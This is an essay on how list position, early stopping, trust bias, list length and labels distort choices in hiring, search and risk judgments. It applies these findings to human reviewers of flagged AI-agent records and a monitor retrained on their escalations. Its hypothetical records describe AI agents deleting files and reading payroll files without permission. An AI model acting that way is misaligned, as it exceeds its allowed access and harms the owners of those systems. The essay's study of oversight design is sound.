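Some people stop because they have filled a quota. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, studied this in hiring, after four months of work with the recruitment staff of a large European company. The staff chose how to sort each pool of applicants, sometimes by surname, and aimed to spend about a minute on each person. Some read the whole pool, while others read only part of it because they mainly wanted to find enough people who met the basic requirements.

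The paper calls these two tasks best-k and good-k, where k is the number of places to fill. For best-k, the screener scores every applicant and takes the k highest. For good-k, the screener follows the cascade model with a larger target, reading applicants in order, selecting each one who reaches the minimum score, and stopping after selecting k. If there is a diversity quota, once the places open to everyone are full, the screener skips applicants outside the protected group until the reserved places are full too.

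Suppose a good-k screener is filling six places from 120 applicants in random order, with no quota. If 60 of the applicants are good enough, the screener will read about 12 on average before stopping. The six people selected are the first six of the 60, so the best applicant in the pool has a 10% chance of being among them. If only 12 are good enough, the screener will read about 56 on average, and the best applicant's chance rises to 50%. Early stopping therefore affects who gets selected most when there are many good applicants. The employer may lose little, because all six are qualified, but the qualified people further down are never considered, and they will be the same people every time if the screener always sorts by surname.

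The paper's simulations, with 10,000 runs for each setting, show the same pattern. In pools with many strong applicants, good-k selected a group almost as good as best-k did, but made up largely of different people. When the initial list was sorted perfectly by quality, both methods selected the same people, and even a moderate rank correlation between order and quality (0.5) brought the two groups close in quality. A good ranking therefore greatly reduces the quality lost by stopping early.

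Even when a screener reads every application, fatigue can affect the scores. Alvarez and colleagues modelled fatigue in two ways. In one, the screener's scores become more erratic with each applicant but stay right on average. In the other, the screener also becomes steadily harsher. Two identical applicants are then treated differently depending on their places in the list, even if the final selection meets every diversity quota.

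When scoring was erratic and the pool had few strong applicants, a tired screener who read everyone selected a worse group than one who stopped early, as long as the minimum score was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring errors grow towards the end of the list, so a screener who picks the six highest scores from the whole list will tend to include some late applicants whose scores are much too high. Erratic scoring can therefore favour late applicants in a full search, while growing harshness works against them.

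These results come from simulated screeners who never take a break, and the assumed fatigue is severe. The typical error on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.2 by the 41st applicant and about 0.6 by the 120th, when the score is almost meaningless. The results show that full search can do worse than partial search, but they don't show how many applications a real person can read before that happens.

### What records of past choices measure

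Companies often use past choices to judge items or to train the next version of a ranking, but those choices depend on both how good an item is and how often people examine its position. Suppose people choose item A, in first place, 24% of the time and item B, in fifth place, 12% of the time. If everyone examines first place and only 40% examine fifth, those who examine B choose it 30% of the time (12% ÷ 40%), compared with 24% for A. B is therefore the better item, even though people choose A twice as often.

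Inverse propensity weighting makes this correction across a whole set of records. The "propensity" is the examination rate, and each choice counts as one divided by the rate at its place:

estimated merit = (sum of 1 ÷ examination rate, over all choices of the item) ÷ (number of times the list showed the item)

If the list showed each item 1,000 times, A's 240 choices count as 1 each, giving 240 ÷ 1,000, or 24%. B's 120 choices count as 2.5 each, giving 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. The method works because an item that people examine 40% of the time gets, on average, only 40% of the choices it would get if they always examined it, and multiplying by 2.5 corrects for this.

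The correction is only as accurate as the examination rates. If 60% of people had examined fifth place, B's merit would be 20%, and A would be the better item. At a rate of 50%, the two would be equal. A company that guesses the rates can therefore introduce new errors into the order.

The safest way to learn the rates is to randomise the order for a while. Each place then holds items of the same average merit, so differences in how often people choose from each place reflect how often they examine it. If people choose the item in first place 20% of the time and the item in fifth place 8% of the time, the examination rate at fifth place is 40% of the rate at first. Swapping pairs of items, as some search experiments do, gives similar information with less disruption. Both approaches assume that rank does not affect how people judge an item once they examine it. The Expedia purchases fit that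 assumption, but if there is trust bias, the weights will be wrong.

Fong's results limit what a short, undisclosed shuffle can show. It measures what people examine given their current beliefs. This is the right measurement for correcting a company's records from the same period, because the same beliefs shaped the choices in them. But it is a poor guide to what people will examine once they are used to a different ranking.

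If people behave as the cascade model describes, fifth place has no single examination rate, because the rate depends on the four items above it. The records can still be useful, because under the model a choice at fifth place implies that the person examined and rejected the first four items and never saw the sixth. An analyst can estimate an item's merit by dividing the number of times people chose it by the number of times they reached it. This estimate is unreliable if people skip items, because it counts skipped items as rejected.

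Low examination rates also make the estimates noisy. In the example, B's estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. If only 2% of people had examined B's place, B would have had about six choices in 1,000, each counting as 50, and the standard error would have been about 12 points. If nobody had examined it, there would have been no choices to weight.

### When the ranking learns from its own effects

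A ranking trained on choices that are not corrected for position can preserve its mistakes. According to Ursu, online travel agents use algorithms that rank hotels partly by their past clicks and purchases. The table shows what such records would contain for items A and B in either order, with the same examination rates as before.

| Order | Share of the time people choose A | Share of the time people choose B |
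|---|---|---|
| A first, B fifth | 24% | 12% |
| B first, A fifth | 9.6% | 30% |

Whichever item starts in first place is chosen more often. If the system sorts by how often items are chosen, that item stays on top, and the next month's records appear to confirm the ranking. More data won't help, because every month repeats the same comparison. An item in fifth place would have to be more than 2.5 times as good as the item in first place to overtake it. B is only 1.25 times as good as A, so it stays behind if it starts in fifth place and A starts in first.

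The feedback loop is stronger in a queue with a cut-off, because reviewers never examine the records below it and so can't escalate them, however serious they are. Suppose the company from the 200-flag case retrains its monitor each month on which records reviewers escalated, and treats all the others as harmless. The monitor is then trained on the three incidents among the 160 unread records as examples of harmless behaviour. It learns to give similar incidents lower scores, which makes reviewers even less likely to see them next time.

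The company should at least label unread records as unknown. Random checks below the cut-off can expose a bad ranking, and they also help here because they raise the examination rate above zero. With four checks a week out of 160 records, each record has a 2.5% chance of being read, so every incident the reviewer recognises there counts as 40. If there are three such incidents a week, the reviewer will read about four of them in a year, for an estimated total of around 160. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 80, but the company would learn that the unread part of the list contains incidents, and the monitor would get some correctly labelled examples from it.

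## How rank changes the judgment of an item already examined

In the examination model, an item's place is assumed to affect only whether people look at it. That assumption fails if people have trust bias, the tendency to judge an examined item more favourably, or as more serious, because it is ranked high. Reviewers with this bias will escalate an ambiguous record more often at place 3 than at place 35, even if they read the whole record both times.

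Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, put this into a formula for clicks on search results. It separates whether an item is good from whether the person who examines it thinks so:

P(person chooses the item at place k) = eₖ × (merit × aₖ + (1 − merit) × bₖ)

Here eₖ is the examination rate at place k, and merit is the chance that the item is good. A person who examines an item at place k judges it good with probability aₖ if it is good and bₖ if it is poor. People can make two kinds of error, which *Approximated Doubly Robust Search Relevance Estimation* (2022) describes as missing a relevant result and clicking on an irrelevant one by mistake. If aₖ and bₖ are the same at every place, people make errors but have no trust bias.

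Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, found simple curves that roughly match the values Agarwal and colleagues had estimated from real clicks on the first five results. In these curves, the chance of accepting a good item falls by one percentage point per place, while the chance of accepting a poor one is inversely proportional to its place, so it halves between first and second. In simulations, they started the curve for poor items at 35% to represent weak trust and at 65% to represent strong trust.

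| Place | Accept a good item | Accept a poor item (weak trust) | Accept a poor item (strong trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 97% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 7% | 13% |

By these figures, people who have examined a good item are only 4 percentage points more likely to accept it in first place than in fifth. For a poor item, the difference is 28 points if trust is weak and 52 if it is strong. Trust bias mainly helps poor items near the top, unlike unequal examination, which mainly hurts good items near the bottom. In a queue of flagged records, reviewers would therefore escalate more harmless records from the first few places. However, the figures come from clicks, and rank may affect reviewers' decisions differently.

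Inverse propensity weighting, which divides each choice by the examination rate, also does not correct for trust bias. Suppose item C is worthless but in first place, which everyone examines, and item D has a merit of 30% but is in fifth place, which 40% of people examine. With weak trust, people choose C 35% of the time and D about 13% of the time. Dividing by the examination rates gives 35% for C and 33% for D, so C still looks better than D.

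Vardasbi and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, no other choice of weights solves the problem. Weights can only scale choices up or down, and trust adds choices that the item did not earn. Their method subtracts the expected number of mistaken choices first:

estimated merit = (share of the time people choose the item − eₖ × bₖ) ÷ (eₖ × (aₖ − bₖ))

This correctly gives 0 for C and 30% for D. In simulations on two large sets of search data, the method produced better rankings than the alternatives once it had more than a million clicks. With few clicks, it did about as well or slightly worse. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes. A small team that records 40 decisions a week will also have far fewer than a million to work with.

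### Swapping and reversing search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions. In the first part of the study, with 29 usable recordings, the students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Unequal attention can't easily explain that gap, but the quality of Google's ranking can, since the first result is usually better.

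The second part therefore varied the order of the results. Six students saw Google's original results, five saw the first two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None suspected any manipulation. Separate judges decided which result summaries were more relevant. The table shows the number of pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' view of the top two | Original order: clicked first / second | Swapped order: clicked first / second |
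|---|---|---|
| First is more relevant | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| Equally relevant | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |
| Second is more relevant | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |

Students chose the first result on 15 of the 24 pages where the second was more relevant, and on 20 of the 24 where the two were equally relevant. Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking enough for it to influence their clicks.

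Another possible explanation is that many students clicked on the first result because it seemed good enough, as the cascade model predicts, without comparing it with the second. In the eye-tracking data from the first part, students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. If the same share applied to the 15 pages above, about eight or nine of those clicks came from students who had seen both summaries. Roughly half of the students who saw both would have picked the worse one. The judges agreed with each other 82.5% of the time, so disagreement about relevance probably doesn't explain all of these choices. But the estimate combines data from two groups of students and is based on only 24 pages.

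The quality of the results clearly mattered too. When the order of the results was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.7 to 4.0, so students did look further down for better results. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, also concluded that higher positions strongly biased students' choices. But the two papers share several authors and the same three conditions, so they may not be independent evidence.

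Keane, O'Brien and Smyth ran a larger test in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* Thirty science students answered 16 questions using an imitation of Google that showed results in either normal or reversed order. The most relevant result received 70% of first clicks at the top and 10% at the bottom. The least relevant of the ten received 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. Another group of students, who saw the results in random order, largely agreed with Google about which were best, so students could recognise the good results.

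Keane and his co-authors doubt that trust is the whole explanation. They suggest that people stop at the first satisfactory result. They also cite earlier work that found the same bias in plain text lists. Their own experiment recorded clicks but not eye movements, so it can't show how many students read the last result and rejected it.

A later replication found that rank had a weaker effect on choices. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, tested 25 students in Germany in 2016. The result Google ranked first received about 80% of first clicks when shown in first place, 55% in second and 50% in tenth. Position had more influence than relevance on where students looked, but less on what they clicked. Most of the students were in library and information studies or related subjects, so they may have been unusually careful searchers.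 They also rated relevance themselves after each task, and clicking on a result could have raised their rating of it.

Like other tests that secretly reorder results, these don't show how much of people's trust in the ranking is misplaced. A search summary is only a few lines long, and Google has information about the page that the reader doesn't, so someone who slightly prefers the second summary may be right to click on the first.

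### A rank that adds no information

Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick removed the hidden information. They analysed basketball votes and ran six online experiments, with more than 3,600 participants in total, according to *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021), a summary by the American Psychological Association.

In one experiment, people chose among six restaurants. Some saw only ratings for food, service and overall quality. Others saw the same ratings plus a ranking, which they knew was based only on the overall ratings, so it added no new information. Among people who saw only the ratings, 30% chose the restaurant with the highest overall rating, compared with 42% of those who also saw the ranking.

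The rank contained no extra information, so all of this 12-point increase is distortion. But it moved people from one reasonable choice to another. The restaurant that gained had the best overall rating and the second-best food, and the obvious alternative had the best food and the second-best overall rating.

The effect also appeared when people chose a gym, a drain cleaner or a job candidate. It didn't depend on the label "#1", since the top option still gained when the labels ran from "#3" to "#8". A reviewer who opens the second page of a queue might therefore favour record 41 just because it has the highest rank on that page. Chun and Larrick also found that the effect is separate from the effect of sorting, so a number beside an item can influence people even if the item stays where it is.

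The basketball data cover 70 years of votes by sports journalists for the all-NBA team, an annual selection of the league's best players. Players who ranked first in points, assists or rebounds per game were more likely to be elected than others with similar overall performance. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the measure of overall performance, win shares, may miss something that journalists value, and leading the league in scoring might be a fair reason to vote for someone.

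Participants in the experiments spent more time reading about the top-ranked option. They learned its strengths and tended to overlook those of the others. The trust-bias formula treats each item as either examined or not, but a person can read one option carefully and skim the next. A difference in judgment that looks like trust in the ranking may therefore come from how thoroughly people read each item. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to control reading time or test what people remembered.

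### Choosing workers from a single page

To study rank in hiring, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to act as employers. For each of three jobs (moving assistance, event staffing and shopping), participants saw ten candidates and picked their top four in order. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for errands and odd jobs. All ten fitted on one page without scrolling, which made participants more likely to look at everyone.

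The page showed how many tasks each candidate had completed, their share of positive reviews and their reliability score. Three of the ten candidates were women. Participants saw the list in one of three orders, assigned at random:

- TaskRabbit's own order, in which the women's average place was 8.
- A random order, in which the average place is 5.5.
- A fairness-adjusted order, in which the women were in places 2, 4 and 6.

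A fairness-adjusted ranking changes the order so that a group gets a chosen share of the top places. Sühr and colleagues used a method called Det-Greedy, which fills the list from the top. At each place it takes the highest-scoring candidate left, unless that would put a group above its maximum share or below its minimum. They set the target at 42% women, which matched the site's workforce. Within each group, candidates kept their original order.

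| Job | Women as first choice: TaskRabbit / random / adjusted | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit / random / adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% / 22.0% / 27.7% | 23.3% / 27.3% / 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% / 22.3% / 28.7% | 29.9% / 30.5% / 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% / 24.5% / 27.8% | 28.5% / 31.3% / 32.9% |

The same women were more likely to be someone's first choice when they were higher on the page. For moving jobs, women's share of first choices differed by 17 percentage points between TaskRabbit's order and the adjusted one, but their share of all four choices differed by only 5 points. Part of this narrowing is arithmetic, because each extra pick brings both shares closer to 30%, which is what they would be if participants picked all ten candidates.

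Rank also predicted selection after Sühr and colleagues controlled for gender, job and the information on the page. In their simpler model, the odds of being chosen first were about nine times as high for a candidate ranked first as for one ranked tenth, if the ten places were equally common in the data. The odds of being among the four candidates chosen were about twice as high. A model that let the factors interact gave smaller coefficients for rank, though still clearly different from zero, so the exact size of the association is uncertain.

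Employers' own preferences still affected their choices under the adjusted order. After controlling for the other factors, women were less likely to be chosen for moving jobs than for event staffing. When the experimenters swapped the genders, so that three of the ten candidates were men, the adjusted order helped the men instead, raising their share of first choices for moving jobs from 17.3% to 25.8%. When women had the stronger profiles, the adjustment did little to raise the total number of women chosen, because they already made up 41–49% of the four choices. In a sample of the longer written explanations, about 12% of participants said they had tried to balance men and women.

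The order changed participants' decisions, but some of the change may have been reasonable. The experimenters told participants in a briefing that candidates had given the platform a full resume, and that an algorithm had used it to rank them partly by how likely they were to do the job well. Someone who believed this had good reason to prefer the higher-ranked of two similar candidates, and the experimenters wrote the briefing to encourage that.

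If participants used rank only as a clue to hidden quality, rank should have mattered most when the visible profiles were similar, and over all four choices it did. When men and women had similar profiles, the adjusted order raised the share of women by an average of 6.7 percentage points across the three jobs. The increase was 4.2 points when the women had completed far fewer tasks and 1.3 points when they had stronger profiles.

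First choices show a different pattern, with the biggest increase, 19 points on average, in the set where the women had stronger profiles, compared with 8 to 9 points in the other two. This could happen if people examined some candidates more than others, since a strong candidate gains more from being noticed. All ten candidates fit on one page, but people may not have read them all, and the study did not track eye movements. Fong and colleagues found that people favoured the top of a ten-item list on a single screen even when they knew the order was random.

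Participants may also have relied too much on the ranking. In the set where the women had completed far fewer tasks, TaskRabbit's scores ranged only from 0.869 for the first candidate to 0.834 for the last. Participants saw the ranks but not the scores, so they couldn't tell how close the candidates were. Some participants saw a random order, which gave them no information about the candidates.

The study by Sühr and colleagues gives good evidence that rank affects hiring choices, but much weaker evidence about how much of the effect is distortion. They asked participants how much they trusted the computer's assessment, but did not report whether those who trusted it more followed the order more closely. Telling some participants that the order was random would have been a better test.

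### The search engine manipulation effect

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson argued that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and called this the search engine manipulation effect. Their evidence came from five experiments with more than 4,500 people in the United States and India.

In the American experiments, people read short descriptions of the candidates in a past election and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates with a special search engine. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, which linked to real web pages, but the order differed. One group saw pages favouring candidate A first, a second saw pages favouring candidate B first, and a third saw a neutral order. Afterwards, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate had risen by between 37% and 63%.

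These are relative increases. In a group that began evenly split, a 37% increase would take the favoured candidate's support from 50% to 68.5%, a gain of 18.5 percentage points, which is still large for one short session. Noticing the bias didn't protect people, since 45% of those who noticed it moved towards the favoured candidate, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Alerts about the bias did weaken the effect in a later British experiment.

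The experiments don't isolate trust bias, because people with different rankings probably read different pages. Someone who spends 15 minutes reading arguments for candidate A has a reason to like A more, whether or not they trust the search engine. This difference in reading could explain the whole shift. To measure trust bias, an experimenter would have to make both groups read the same pages and change only the ranks shown with them.

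Epstein has also claimed that such manipulation could change the outcome of more than 25% of national elections. For example, suppose 10% of voters are undecided and evenly split, and a biased ranking raises the favoured candidate's support among them from 50% to 60%. That candidate gains one point across the whole electorate and the opponent loses one, so the margin changes by two points. Many elections are decided by less than that, but the calculation assumes that every undecided voter uses the biased search engine, that the effect lasts until they vote, and that news, friends and the opposing campaign do not reverse any of it.

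The experiment in India partly answers this objection. Its participants were about 2,000 undecided voters in the 2014 national election, who knew the candidates and were in the middle of a real campaign. They too moved towards the candidate the ranking favoured. But the experimenters measured what people said after a single session, not how they voted. The results make it likely that a biased order can sway undecided people in the short term, but they support a figure of 25% of elections much less.

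### Why Expedia's customers behaved differently

On Expedia, a hotel's position in the randomly ordered lists had no detectable effect on whether people booked it after clicking. A small effect is possible, but an effect as large as the one in the restaurant experiment, where the top option's share rose by 40%, would have been detected.

The contrast is partly explained by the studies measuring different decisions. In the search experiments, people examined an item by reading a short summary and chose it by clicking. On Expedia, the click came before the decision that showed no effect. Clicks on Google are therefore best compared with clicks on Expedia, and position affected both. Some of the effect on Expedia's clicks could have been trust bias among people who looked at two hotels in the list and opened the higher one.

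Three other differences could matter. What follows is inference, since none of these experiments varied them separately.

The quality of an item may have been easier to judge on Expedia, because a full hotel page gives more evidence than a two-line search summary or three numbers about a job candidate. When the other evidence has already made a person nearly certain that an item is good, a high rank changes their judgment less, even if they weigh everything correctly. Suppose a high rank doubles a person's odds that an item is good. Someone who was 50% sure becomes 67% sure, but someone who was already 95% sure only reaches 97%.

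People may also have differed in whether they believed the ranking used information they lacked. Sühr's participants had heard that the algorithm had more information than they did, and most people assume something similar about Google. A travel site has less information about a traveller's budget and taste than the traveller does. But hidden information can't be the whole explanation, because the restaurant ranking used none and still changed choices.

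The last difference is whether people had to choose. Sühr's participants had to name four candidates, so even a slight preference for higher ranks could settle a close decision. Expedia's customers could leave without booking, and after most clicks they did. A slight preference matters less when people can reject every item. But the Google experiments suggest that the effect doesn't require a forced choice. In the swapped condition, students clicked on neither of the top two results on 64 of 114 pages, but when they did click on one of the two, they still favoured the first.

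Reviewers of flagged AI records resemble Sühr's participants in that the records are often ambiguous and the reviewers may believe the monitor detected something that isn't obvious in the text. But reviewers don't have to escalate a fixed number of records, which should weaken the effect of rank. If this reasoning is right, trust bias will be strongest for ambiguous records near the top of a queue and weak for clear cases anywhere in it. A company could test this by showing the same records to different reviewers at random positions in the queue, requiring them to read each record in full, and comparing the effect of rank on clear and ambiguous records.

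## Reference points: the top item, the length of the list and the cut-off

A rank shows where an item stands in its list, and people can judge the item against different reference points, which are the values, items or cut-offs they compare it with. A reviewer reading the third of 200 records may compare it with the two above it, the 197 below it, the records on either side, the line on the screen that separates "critical" from "high", or its own position yesterday. The same record can look serious or minor depending on which reference point the reviewer uses.

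Most of the relevant experiments come from consumer research, where the top item on a list is the best one rather than the most dangerous. The effects may not be equally large in a queue of alerts.

### Distance from the top

In one experiment from *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations* (Barnea, Moon and Silverman, 2026), managers with hiring experience compared a candidate who ranked 3rd of 12 employees in one department with a candidate who ranked 6th of 24 in another. Both were at the 25th percentile, but the managers preferred the candidate from the smaller department, even when they saw the two side by side.

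*Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?*, a paper from Bocconi University, reports eight preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In a laboratory study with a real choice between two identical pens, most people took the one described as 2nd of 8 in its category over the one described as 4th of 16. The same preference appeared for restaurants, hiking trails and employee bonuses.

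Barnea and colleagues suggest that people mainly count how many places separate an item from the top. The item in second place has one above it and the item in fourth place has three, so second looks better however long the list is. The preference weakened when the experimenters drew attention to the number of items ranked below, which participants could have worked out for themselves. People make a similar mistake with risks. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* notes that most people consider a risk of 1,286 in 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as high.

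But some of the preference for shorter lists is reasonable. An item ranked 2nd of 8 ranks above six of the other seven items (86%), while one ranked 4th of 16 ranks above 12 of the other 15 (80%). If both lists are random samples from the same population, the item ranked 2nd of 8 is the better one 55% of the time. For 3rd of 12 against 6th of 24, the figure is 54%. Someone who must choose and knows nothing else should therefore take the item from the shorter list, so the choice of pens is not clear evidence of distortion.

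An experiment with reusable water bottles is better evidence. Participants preferred the bottle from the shorter list even though its percentile was worse. A small statistical advantage for shorter lists could justify this preference only if the two percentiles were very close.

Rank within a group can matter more when people judge items separately. Leclerc, Hsee and Nunes (2005), in *Narrow Focusing*, found that people could rate a high-ranking model from a low-status brand above a low-ranking model from a high-status brand, provided they did not see the two together. Similarly, if a company keeps separate queues for its test machines and its payroll servers, the top record in the test queue may look more urgent than the 20th in the payroll queue, even though the payroll servers matter more.

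### Longer lists

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that a longer list makes an item look better. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* describes ten studies by the marketing researcher Vivian Jieru Xie and her collaborators. In one, people rated the same three films after seeing them in a list of the top 3 or the top 20. Those who saw the longer list rated all three films higher and gave them more similar ratings.

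The amounts people were willing to pay followed the same pattern. People would pay more for the caterers ranked first and fifth when the list showed 20 companies than when it showed five, but the difference between what they would pay for the two was smaller. At a campus bakery with more than 30 kinds of pastry, the researchers displayed a list of either the five or the 20 best sellers. The longer list raised sales of the top pastry without changing total sales. The bakery test measured real purchases, but the longer list may also have been easier to notice.

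The two sets of studies hold different things constant. Xie and her collaborators kept the rank the same and changed the length, so second of 3 competed with second of 20. Barnea and colleagues kept the percentile the same, so a longer list also meant a lower rank. Both results are possible if people care about the distance from the top and, separately, about the share of the list that an item beats:

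appeal = b × (items below ÷ length of list) − a × (items above)

Here a and b are the weights a person gives to the two comparisons. The table uses invented values of 0.1 for a and 1 for b.

| Item | Items above | Share of the list below | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd of 8 | 1 | 75% | 0.65 |
| 4th of 16 | 3 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 2nd of 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 2nd of 20 | 1 | 90% | 0.80 |

An item scores higher in the shorter list when its percentile is the same in both, and higher in the longer list when its rank is the same. The gap between neighbouring places is a + b ÷ length, which is 0.43 in a list of three and 0.15 in a list of 20, so differences also look smaller in longer lists. These three patterns hold for any positive weights. The water bottle result also requires a to be large enough to outweigh the worse percentile. The formula shows only that the findings are compatible, and other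 formulas could show the same.

The film study is a clear case of distortion. Isaac (2024) explains in *Revisiting The Psychology Of Rankings* that the films came from a published top 250 and that the effect appeared even when everyone knew this. *The Godfather* was therefore second of 250 for both groups, and the number of films on the page gave no further information about it. People apparently judged the film's rank against the length of the list they could see.

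If the same thing happens with alerts, a screen that shows 20 of the 200 flagged records will make the top record look more serious than a screen that shows five. It will also make the first and fifth records look more alike. This could change which record a team leader picks, but the direction is hard to predict. Xie and her collaborators found that the effect on final choices depended on whether people cared more about an item's own rating or about the difference between items. (The best number of items to show is a separate question, since it also affects how much people read.)

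### Cut-offs and labels

People also divide long lists into groups, even when the list has no dividing lines. *The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) found in six studies that people exaggerate the difference between neighbouring items on either side of a round number. A move from 11th to 10th place impressed them more than a move from 10th to 9th. The boundaries were at numbers ending in zero or five, such as 10 and 25, and not at the change from two digits to one. Isaac and Schindler suggest this happens because people use round numbers so often that they come to mind easily.

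A reviewer may therefore see a bigger difference between records 10 and 11 than between records 9 and 10, whatever their scores. The effect could be strongest for someone preparing a shortlist of ten, who has a practical reason to care about the boundary.

A round cut-off can also make a weaker claim more persuasive. SmartCompany, an Australian business publication, reports six experiments in which consumers favoured brands that advertised a place in the "top 10" over those that advertised a place in the "top nine". This preference may be reasonable even though every top-nine brand is also in the top 10, because a brand that says "top nine" is probably ninth, while one that says "top 10" could be sixth. The full title of the underlying paper, *Is Top 10 Better than Top 9?* (Isaac, Brough and Grayson, 2016), also refers to the role of consumers' expectations, which fits this explanation. The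 reasoning doesn't hold for a queue where software applies the same cut-off to every record.

Labels such as "critical" make the boundaries explicit. Suppose three records score 8.9, 8.0 and 7.9, and the software labels scores of 8 and above "critical" and the next group "high". The labels hide the gap of 0.9 between the first two records and emphasise the gap of 0.1 between the last two. A reviewer who can see the scores and understands the scale learns nothing more from the label, unless the company's rules require a particular action for it.

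The best evidence on labels comes from the courts. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises an experiment by Varela and colleagues with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. The participants read about a sexual offender with a score of 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The experimenters explained the score in one of three ways.

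| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Low risk | High risk |
| Comparison with the typical sex offender's rate | Three quarters of it | 2.91 times it |
| Share of men with this score rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

People who read the category rated the high-scoring offender as a clearly greater risk than the low-scoring one. In the other two groups, the difference between the ratings of the two offenders was not statistically significant, although the rearrest rate for a score of 6 was more than three times the rate for a score of 1. Almost 80% of those who read that the offender's rate was three quarters of the typical one still said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

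Both numbers and labels can distort judgment. People who saw only numbers largely ignored a real difference in risk. The label made them respond to it, but may also have made them overreact. In a simulated hearing on whether to confine an offender, *Risk assessment communication difficulties* (Krauss, Cook and Klapatch, 2018) found that people generally overestimated the chance of reoffending, especially when they read that the risk was in a high category.

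Krauss and colleagues used four levels of risk. Mock jurors were more likely to confine offenders at higher levels only when the expert used verbal labels, and even then they treated the four levels roughly as two, "low" and "high". Having to make a yes-or-no decision may have contributed to this. A reviewer who must escalate or close each record also has only two options, so four urgency labels may affect the reviewer's decisions little more than two would.

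Labels also depend on where someone puts the boundaries. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk tools in criminal justice, argues that these boundaries seldom have a legal or theoretical basis. Agencies often adjust the scores until the share of people at each level matches what they expected. Similarly, a security team that always marked the top 5% of alerts "critical" would have critical alerts even in a quiet week, whereas a fixed score threshold might produce none.

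A display can show, instead of a label, how often items with a given score turned out to be real cases. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, used a screen with a chart showing what share of children at each risk score were in foster care within two years. When a report concerned several children, the screen emphasised the highest of their scores. The chart gives the worker a reference point outside the current list, but the jury experiment suggests that people may not make much use of a percentage.

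### Similar but less serious neighbours

A nearby item can change a choice between two others. Suppose a team leader can take only one record to a meeting. In record A, an AI agent deleted 300 files from a test machine, and in record B, an agent read five payroll files without permission. The two are hard to compare. Now add record C, in which an agent deleted 40 files from a similar test machine. C is clearly less serious than A, but not clearly less serious than B. If adding C makes the leader more likely to choose A, C is a decoy.

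Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for this effect in records of Chinese web searches by 103 participants in three earlier studies. They counted one result as a decoy for another if the two had similar content and were within five places of each other, and outside assessors had judged the decoy much less relevant. They compared results that had a decoy with similar results that had none.

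In the raw data, people clicked more often on results with a decoy in only one of the three datasets (30.6% against 17.5%). In the other two, the differences were zero and two percentage points. After adjustment for rank, search task and participant, the odds of a click were higher with a decoy in all three datasets, by 24%, 44% and 141%.

These figures may not measure the effect of decoys at all. The adjustment left out the relevance of the result itself, so people may just have clicked more often on more relevant results. A result counted as having a decoy only if it was much more relevant than another result on the page, which means the least relevant results could only be in the comparison group.

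Participants also rated results with a decoy as more useful, but the analysis counted every unclicked result as zero, so more clicks alone would raise the average. In the largest dataset, the average rating among clicked results was almost the same with and without a decoy (3.8 for both).

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Eickhoff that bears more directly on reviewing. Paid online assessors gave a document a higher relevance grade when they saw it beside a clearly inferior one. In an alert queue, similar records often appear close together because one fault can trigger many alerts, so there would be plenty of opportunities for such an effect. (This is separate from threshold priming, which comes from items graded earlier.)

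People may depend less on neighbouring items when they can compare an item with something outside the list. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports that surrounding options affect people less when they say what they would pay for an item than when they choose between items. The proposed reason is that naming a price makes people think of what similar goods cost elsewhere. By analogy, asking a reviewer how many hours of work an incident would cause might produce steadier answers than asking which of two incidents is worse, although the estimates could be poor.

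### Movement since the last list

Isaac also describes research by Pandey, Tripathi and Jain in which people judged an item more favourably if it had risen to its current rank than if it had fallen to it. People seemed to treat the movement as momentum.

In a queue sorted by urgency, this would make a record that rose from 30th to 12th look more worrying than one that fell from 3rd to 12th. Sometimes it should, because if the system raised the record's score on new evidence, the situation may be getting worse. But if colleagues closed 18 of the records above it overnight, it would rise just as far without any change in its score. An arrow marking the record's movement would look the same in both cases, unless it was based on the change in score rather than rank.

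### Gains and losses

Prospect theory is the best-known account of how reference points affect decisions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) to explain choices between gambles. They argued that people attach value to gains and losses rather than to their final wealth, which is called reference dependence. Someone who expected a bonus of $1,000 and receives $600 may feel that they have lost $400, while someone who expected nothing may feel that they have gained $600.

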